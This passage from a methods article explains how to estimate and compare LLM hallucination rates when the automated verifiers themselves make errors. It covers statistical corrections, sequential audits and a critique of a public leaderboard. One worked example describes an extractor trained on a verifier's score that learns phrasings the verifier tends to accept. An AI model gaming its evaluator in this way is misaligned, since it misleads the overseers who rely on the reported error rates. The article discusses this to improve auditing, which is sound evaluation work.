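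In another audit, only three of the 25 tweets happened to be misclassified. The test based on human labels alone therefore certified the classifier, but the judge-based test correctly did not, because the observed flag rate of 43.7% was well above the expected 30%. A 5% risk describes how often a procedure fails over many audits, and nobody can tell from the certificate whether a particular audit was one of those failures.

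### Assuming limits on the verifier's error rates

The oracle gap would be smaller if the auditor already knew something about the verifier. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use such knowledge in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. They fit the hallucination rate and the verifier's error rates by maximum likelihood, but restrict sensitivity and specificity to set limits.

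Suppose a developer is sure that the example's verifier has a sensitivity between 70% and 90% and a specificity between 94% and 96%. With the flag rate of 8.75%, the Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a hallucination rate between 3.3% and 7.2%, apart from a small sampling error. This range doesn't require any human labels, but they can narrow it.

#### Where the limits come from

In the first version of the paper, the limits come from outside the audit, for example from model documentation or tests on related tasks. One experiment used 50 human labels and 10,000 verdicts on a classifier of toxic comments. The judge had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 94.7%. Shen and colleagues centred the limits on its sensitivity and specificity on a hate-speech dataset, which were 94.8% and 93.7%. The constrained method had a lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true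 rate) than PPI++ and the other practical methods. This was a favourable case, because the judge's error rates on the two datasets differed by only about one percentage point.

The current version, *Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead calculates the limits from the audit. It uses 75% credible intervals, each of which has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a starting assumption about which values are plausible. This avoids relying on outside claims but adds no new evidence, because the method already uses the same labels to fit the error rates.

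The reported gain is correspondingly small. Mean squared error falls by about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. It falls by up to about 30% if the researchers also group the items by the judge's confidence.

The result is also an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. If the two 75% intervals each contain their true value 75% of the time and their errors are independent, both do so only 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues assess the method by its mean squared error, which does not measure how often a bound would hold.

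#### What happens if the limits are wrong

If the limits exclude the true error rates, the estimate can remain biased however many facts people label, as long as the number of verdicts grows in proportion. The bias depends mainly on

h × (error in the assumed sensitivity) + (1 − h) × (error in the assumed rate of wrong flags).

At a hallucination rate of 5%, a one-point error in specificity therefore matters 19 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity.

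Slightly wrong limits on sensitivity and specificity can still make a small audit more accurate. Suppose a developer fixes the example's sensitivity at the correct 80%, but its specificity at 94% instead of 95%. With 100 random labels and 10,000 verdicts, the large-sample formulas from Shen and colleagues give a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 without any limits. The two methods are equally accurate at about 200 labels, and with more labels the false assumption increases the error.

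Even a small bias is a more serious problem for a guarantee. Feng and colleagues also tried adding limits to their test, and the test then correctly certified more good systems. They warn that if the limits are false, the risk of certifying a failing system can rise above the chosen 5%, and they recommend limits only to people who are highly confident in them.

The constrained method also performs poorly when failures are very rare. In one simulation, Shen and colleagues combined 100 human labels with 10,000 verdicts from a judge with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The true failure rate was 1%. The estimates averaged 1.8%, but their mean squared error was 0.006, a typical error of 7.7 percentage points. Counting the failures among the 100 human labels alone would give a typical error of about one percentage point.

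The average is so close to the truth, and the typical error so large, that a few of the 1,000 runs must have been very wrong. More than a third of random audits of this size contain no failures, so they provide no information about the judge's sensitivity. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not separate the unknowns well when one class is so rare. A team with a very accurate extractor should therefore check the constrained estimate against the simple count before using it.

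### Stopping an audit early

Labels are expensive, so an auditor may want to check the result after every batch and stop once it is good enough. With ordinary confidence intervals, this makes a false guarantee more likely, because every check is another chance for a lucky result.

Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 1%, so a claim that it is below 1% would be false. An auditor labels 299 accepted facts and stops if all are supported. If not, the auditor continues to 473 labels and stops if there is only one miss, then continues to 628 and stops if there are only two. Each of these rules has a risk of about 5% on its own, but using them one after another adds up:

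| Labels at which the auditor checks | Total risk of a false claim |
|---|---|
| 299 | 5.0% |
| 299 and 473 | 7.6% |
| 299, 473 and 628 | 9.3% |

An auditor who kept extending the audit in this way and never gave up would eventually make the false claim with certainty.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every label, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) calls this property "anytime validity". The auditor can use the results so far to decide when to stop, and the current interval still has at least 95% confidence. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) traces confidence sequences to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967.

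An auditor can build such a guarantee by keeping a running score. To test whether the miss rate is below 1%, the auditor starts with a score of 1. After checking each randomly chosen accepted fact, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99 if the fact is supported and by 0.2 if it is not. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a miss rate of 0.2%, divided by its probability at 1%.

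If the true miss rate is 1%, the score stays the same on average, since 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. At higher miss rates, it falls on average. At a miss rate of 1% or more, the score reaches 20 in at most one audit in twenty, however long the auditor continues, because otherwise the average score would exceed 1. The auditor can therefore claim a miss rate below 1% as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong.

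This flexibility requires more labels than an audit with a fixed size:

| Missed facts found | Labels needed if the size is fixed in advance | Labels needed with the running score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

With a fixed size, however, the auditor has to choose one row before starting, while the running score lets the auditor continue after a miss. The choice of 0.2% affects only the length of the audit, not the validity of the claim, as long as the auditor makes it beforehand. To get a confidence sequence, the auditor keeps a similar score for every possible miss rate and excludes each rate whose score has reached 20.

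Newer methods also use model predictions to reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference*, several language models judge every item as it arrives, and a random draw decides whether a person also labels it. The draws keep the long-run share of human labels within a set limit, and the method combines these labels with the models' judgments. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* works with a fixed dataset and uses predicted corrections to choose which records people check. In its experiments, this typically reached the target precision with substantially fewer checks than other anytime-valid methods.

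Anytime validity lets the auditor stop at any point, but it doesn't cover changes to the verifier. If the developers rewrite the verifier's instruction after the first missed fact, the auditor still has to draw a fresh sample and restart the score at 1.

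## Comparing systems and reusing an earlier audit

Developers often use hallucination rates to choose between two systems, so which system hallucinates less may matter more to them than either rate. If the verifier is better than guessing and equally sensitive and specific on both systems, it flags the system that hallucinates more at a higher rate. If the verifier's error rates differ between the systems, it can flag the worse system less often.

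Suppose extractor A, from the running example, has a hallucination rate of 5%, and extractor B has a rate of 6%. The verifier catches 80% of the unsupported facts from each. It accepts 95% of A's supported facts but 97% of B's, perhaps because B stays closer to the wording of the source.

| Share of all facts | Extractor A | Extractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 5.00% | 6.00% |
| Correctly flagged | 4.00% | 4.80% |
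| Wrongly flagged | 4.75% | 2.82% |
| Flag rate | 8.75% | 7.62% |

B appears better by 1.1 points. With 10,000 facts from each extractor, the 95% interval for this difference runs from 0.4 to 1.9 points, so the wrong order appears statistically significant. Running the verifier on more facts would narrow the interval without correcting the order.

A specificity of 95.8% on B would make the two flag rates equal. To measure a difference in specificity to within 0.8 points, people would have to label about 5,300 supported facts from each extractor. Measuring the difference in hallucination rates to within one point requires labeling only about 4,000 randomly chosen facts from each. When two systems are this close, comparing them by hand therefore takes less labeling than showing that the verifier is equally accurate on both.

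### When only the hallucination rate changes

Since labels are expensive, developers may want to audit the verifier on one system and reuse the results for the next. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this even if the hallucination rate changes, as long as the verifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered estimates become biased when the hallucination rate changes in this way.

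Suppose extractor C has a hallucination rate of 10%, and the verifier has its usual error rates on it. The flag rate is 12.5%. Reusing a large audit of extractor A gives these estimates:

| Method | Estimate for extractor C (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 8.75% |
| PPI++ | 6.7% |

Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts 3.75 points, the gap between the flag rate and the hallucination rate on A, but on C the gap is only 2.5 points. PPI++ relies on A's flag precision (46%) and miss rate among accepted facts (1.1%). Both are higher on C, at 64% and 2.3%, because they rise with the hallucination rate.

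Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the PPI++ estimate can be corrected by setting the weight to 1/J instead of the value that minimises sampling error. In the example, that gives 5% + 1.33 × (12.5% − 8.75%) = 10%. But with this weight, PPI++ is the same formula as Rogan–Gladen. The greater precision of PPI++ comes from labels on the system being measured, so an auditor without such labels loses that advantage.

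The two papers therefore agree on the algebra but differ on how far to trust the assumption that a verifier makes the same errors on every system. The assumption is demanding because when a hallucination rate changes, the mix of errors usually changes too. For example, if a batch of bad scans doubles the rate, most of the new errors will be misread characters, which the verifier may catch more or less often than the old errors.

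### When the verifier's errors change too

Fiedler also derives the bias that results when the error rates differ between systems. In the terms used here, the corrected hallucination rate of the new system is off by

[h × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − h) × (change in specificity)] / J.

Here h is the new system's true rate, J comes from the audited system, and each change is the new system's value minus the audited system's. For extractor B, the bias is −0.94 × 0.02 / 0.75 = −2.5 points, so reusing the audit gives an estimated hallucination rate of 3.5% instead of the true 6%. With a weaker verifier whose J is 0.3, the same two-point change in specificity would cause a bias of −6.3 points, which is larger in magnitude than B's true rate.

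If the flag rates rank two systems in the wrong order, correcting both with the same audit won't fix the ranking. Both corrections subtract the same number and divide by the same J, so the corrected difference is the difference in flag rates divided by J. For A and B, the correction widens B's false lead from 1.1 percentage points to 1.5.

In one of Fiedler's simulations, two models' true accuracies differed by 5 percentage points, and the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and up to 0.6 on the other. When J differed most, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with labels from each model stayed comparatively stable.

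### A comparison with known answers

Fiedler then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoned through each question to an answer. Fiedler removed the final answer letter and asked two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the answer key instead of human labels.

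A random third of the questions served as the audit. The shared correction used only Qwen's answers to them, as if Qwen were the system already in use and Gemma 3 a new candidate. PPI++ used half of these questions but took both models' answers, so it needed the same number of labels. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge:

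| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared audit | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate audits, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

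Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but the shared audit put it 33 points behind Qwen. Mistral Large wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. That difference alone lowered Gemma 3's raw score by about 19 points. The shared correction divided the raw gap of 12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38, which widened it to 33 points.

Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval excluded the true difference. It overestimated the lead by a similar amount with the other judge or with twice the labels.

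Fiedler takes this overshoot as a sign that even PPI++ becomes unreliable when the judge is this poor, but an unlucky audit could also explain it. The judges' J on Gemma 3 was only 0.09 and 0.18, so PPI++ gave their verdicts little weight and came close to a simple count of Gemma 3's audited answers. All four PPI++ estimates also drew on the same third of the questions. If Gemma 3 did unusually well on those questions, or Qwen unusually badly, all four would overshoot.

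In mathematics, the two models were practically tied. The raw verdicts and the shared audit both put Qwen ahead with either judge, and their intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave estimates of the difference close to zero with no more labels than the shared audit, which is a strong argument for dividing a fixed number of labels between the systems instead of using them all on one.

The raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by nearly the same amount, so the raw difference was +2.5 points, close to the true difference of +2.6. The shared correction changed the estimate to +12.6.

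### The difference in J as a warning sign

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference in J between systems and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is strong evidence against using one audit for both systems. This check would have shown a clear problem in biology, where J with Mistral Large as the judge was 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

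An interval for the difference in J that includes zero doesn't show that two systems can safely share an audit. In mathematics, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 on Gemma 3 and 0.67 on Qwen. The interval for the difference ran from −0.14 to 0.08, yet the shared audit put Qwen ahead by 5.7 points (interval 1.0 to 10.6). When two systems are nearly tied, even a slight difference in the judge's errors between them can make one falsely appear better.

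J also adds two error rates, so opposite changes in them can cancel. On engineering questions, Mistral Large, the judge, caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference clearly excluded zero. But it was also somewhat more likely to accept Gemma 3's correct answers, so the interval for the difference in J included zero. With the shared audit, Gemma 3 appeared to lead by 20.8 points, but its true lead was 1.2 points.

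The same can happen with extracted facts. If the verifier's sensitivity on extractor B were 78% instead of 80%, its J would be exactly 0.75 on both extractors. B's flag rate would be 7.5%, still below A's 8.75%, so the flag rates would still rank the extractors in the wrong order. An auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

Calculating any of these differences requires labels from both systems, so the check requires much of the labeling that a shared audit was supposed to avoid. Fiedler acknowledges this but points out that once a judge has proved stable on a particular set of systems, later evaluations of them can share an audit. Until then, the auditor can use the labels from both systems directly in PPI++.

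Running both extractors on the same documents makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult document then affects both. To calculate the interval, the auditor should resample whole documents and keep both extractors' facts from each document together.

### Changes that call for new labels

The old sensitivity and specificity may no longer apply after any of the following changes. Sometimes the human labels are still valid, and the auditor only has to rerun the verifier on the labeled items.

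| Change | Are the old human labels still valid? | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| New extractor | Only for the old extractor's facts | Label a random sample of the new facts |
| New type of document | Only for the old documents | Label a random sample from the new documents |
| New verifier model or prompt | Yes, unless the developers used them for tuning | Run the new verifier on the labelled facts; if they were used for tuning, label a fresh sample |
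| New retrieval program | Yes, with the same exception | Retrieve the evidence again and rerun the verifier |
| New edition of the source | No, because it may support different facts | Extract and label again |

The type of document can matter as much as the choice of verifier. Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on 11 datasets with the same models and settings, and its balanced accuracy ranged from 60% to 91%. That is a J of 0.20 on the hardest dataset and 0.81 on the easiest.

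### Systems selected or trained on the verifier's score

A verifier's error rates also change when developers use its verdicts to improve the system. In the simplest case, they delete every fact that the verifier flags. In the running example, this leaves 9,125 facts, of which 100 are unsupported. If the verifier gives the same verdicts again, it flags none of them, so its sensitivity on the remaining facts is 0% and its specificity is 100%. The true hallucination rate has fallen from 5% to 1.1%, but correcting the new flag rate of zero with the old audit's error rates would give an estimate of −6.7%.

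Training a system on the verifier's score has a similar but more gradual effect. Suppose the 500 unsupported facts consist of 400 wrong numbers, of which the verifier catches 90%, and 100 lost conditions, of which it catches 40%. Training rewards the extractor for every accepted fact, so it learns to avoid wrong numbers, and their count falls to 100. It also learns to write shorter facts, which pass more easily, and lost conditions rise to 200. The true rate is now 3%, but the verifier's sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 57%. If its specificity stays at 95%, correcting with the old audit gives a rate of 2.1%. If the extractor has also learned phrasings that the verifier tends to accept, and specificity rises to 97%, the corrected rate is below zero.

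Choosing among several prompts or models by flag rate carries the same risk. The one with the lowest rate may hallucinate less, or it may make errors that this verifier tends to miss.

In the cardiology pipeline of Masimov and colleagues, the verifier's estimated sensitivity may have fallen from 39% to about 10% after a model rewrote the answers to address the problems it had flagged. The verifier flagged 49 real errors in the final answers, and the 10% figure assumes that the estimated 452 errors it had accepted at the start were still there. The estimate of 452 is very uncertain, but a drop is unsurprising because the rewriting targeted only errors that the verifier could detect.

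People should therefore label a fresh sample from the final system. A second verifier that was not used in the selection can help, although it may make some of the same mistakes as the first.

### Vectara's public leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, publishes a leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when they summarise a text. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on 22 October 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon hallucinated more often (12.1%) than its older Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0%).

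According to Vectara's announcement of the current version of its leaderboard, each model summarises more than 7,700 unpublished articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (word fragments). A verifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is therefore the share of summaries with a hallucination, not the share of facts, and it excludes articles that a model declined to summarise.

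#### What is known about the verifier's errors

The leaderboard uses a commercial version, HHEM-2.3, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, an article that compares it with the free HHEM-2.1-Open. Vectara may have updated the verifier since. The article gives sensitivity (as "recall") and balanced accuracy on MeetingBank, a set of summaries of meetings, and specificity follows from these two:

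| Source text | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4,608 characters | 58.6% | 97.2% | 0.56 |
| Longer | 73.2% | 98.8% | 0.72 |

On summaries from RAGTruth, another public dataset, the sensitivity of HHEM-2.3 was at least 75.8%. This may overstate its sensitivity on other data, because Vectara may have trained HHEM-2.3, the commercial version, partly on RAGTruth's training examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vectara did so with the open version.

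None of these figures comes from the leaderboard's own articles, and Vectara's description of the leaderboard doesn't report a human audit. FaithBench, a dataset that Tamber and colleagues use, contains human labels for summaries of 75 articles from the earlier leaderboard, but it uses articles on which automatic detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open, disagreed most. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy on whole summaries was 52.6% there, barely better than guessing, compared with 64% to 77% on three other datasets. The FaithBench labels can't be used to correct the leaderboard because the articles were again selected based on the detectors' verdicts.

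#### Which gaps could be verifier error

The MeetingBank figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that sensitivity can lie anywhere between 58.6% and 73.2% for a given model, and specificity anywhere between 97.2% and 98.8%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a range of true rates for each published one:

| Model | Published rate | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 4.0% to 7.7% |
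| Lowest of the four newest models | 6.5% | 5.3% to 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% to 10.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.1% | 13.3% to 19.0% |
| Highest of the four newest models | 19.2% | 23.3% to 31.4% |

The first three ranges overlap, so these models could all have a true rate of 7%. A one-point difference in specificity could explain the gap between 5.6% and 6.5%. Sampling error alone is too small to explain it, with a margin of only about 0.8 points at 7,700 summaries per model. The leaderboard therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 hallucinates less than the best of the newest models.

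The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon is harder to attribute to verifier error alone. If both models had the same true rate, the verifier's specificity would have to be about five or six points lower on the newer one. That is several times the difference between the two rows for MeetingBank, but much less than the 24 points that Fiedler found between two models in biology. Explaining GPT-4.1's lead over the model at 19.2% in the same way would require a difference of about 14 points. These larger gaps are probably real, although verifier error may make them look larger or smaller than they are.

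Part of a gap may also come from the length of the summaries. A longer summary contains more facts, and one unsupported fact makes the whole summary count as a hallucination. In August 2025, an earlier version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed average lengths of 72 words for GPT-4.1 and 96 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. If one model had a hallucination rate of 5.6%, a second model that made errors equally often per fact but wrote a third more facts would have a rate of about 7.4%. The second model's summaries really would contain errors more often, even though each statement was just as reliable.

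#### Other versions and another verifier

On that earlier leaderboard, GPT-5 at its high setting had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4.1, 1.4% against 2.0%. On the current one, GPT-5 had a rate above 10% at launch, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1. Between the two versions, Vectara replaced about 1,000 short documents with longer and harder ones, changed the prompt and updated the verifier. The published rates can't show which of these changes reversed the order.

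Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, also built a second leaderboard with a different verifier, FaithJudge. It gives a language model summaries of an article in which people have already marked the hallucinations, then has the model judge a new summary of the same article. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.94% for GPT-4.1. The main leaderboard has them in the opposite order, at 7.0% and 5.6%. The two leaderboards use different documents, and FaithJudge also covers tasks other than summaries, so this isn't a clean test of the verifiers, but it is another reason not to rely on the order of these two models.

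FaithJudge's own error rates don't carry over to its leaderboard either. On FaithBench, it wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound summaries, or 13%. If it made this error as often on the leaderboard, a model that never hallucinated would have a hallucination rate of about 13%, twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate.

A modest audit could confirm the larger gaps on the main leaderboard. Suppose people labelled 100 flagged and 100 accepted summaries, randomly chosen, from each of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. If the error rates were the same as for shorter MeetingBank texts, the corrected rates would be about 5% and 17%, and the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. That would be precise enough to confirm the 12-point gap, but not nearly precise enough to rank GPT-4.1 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.
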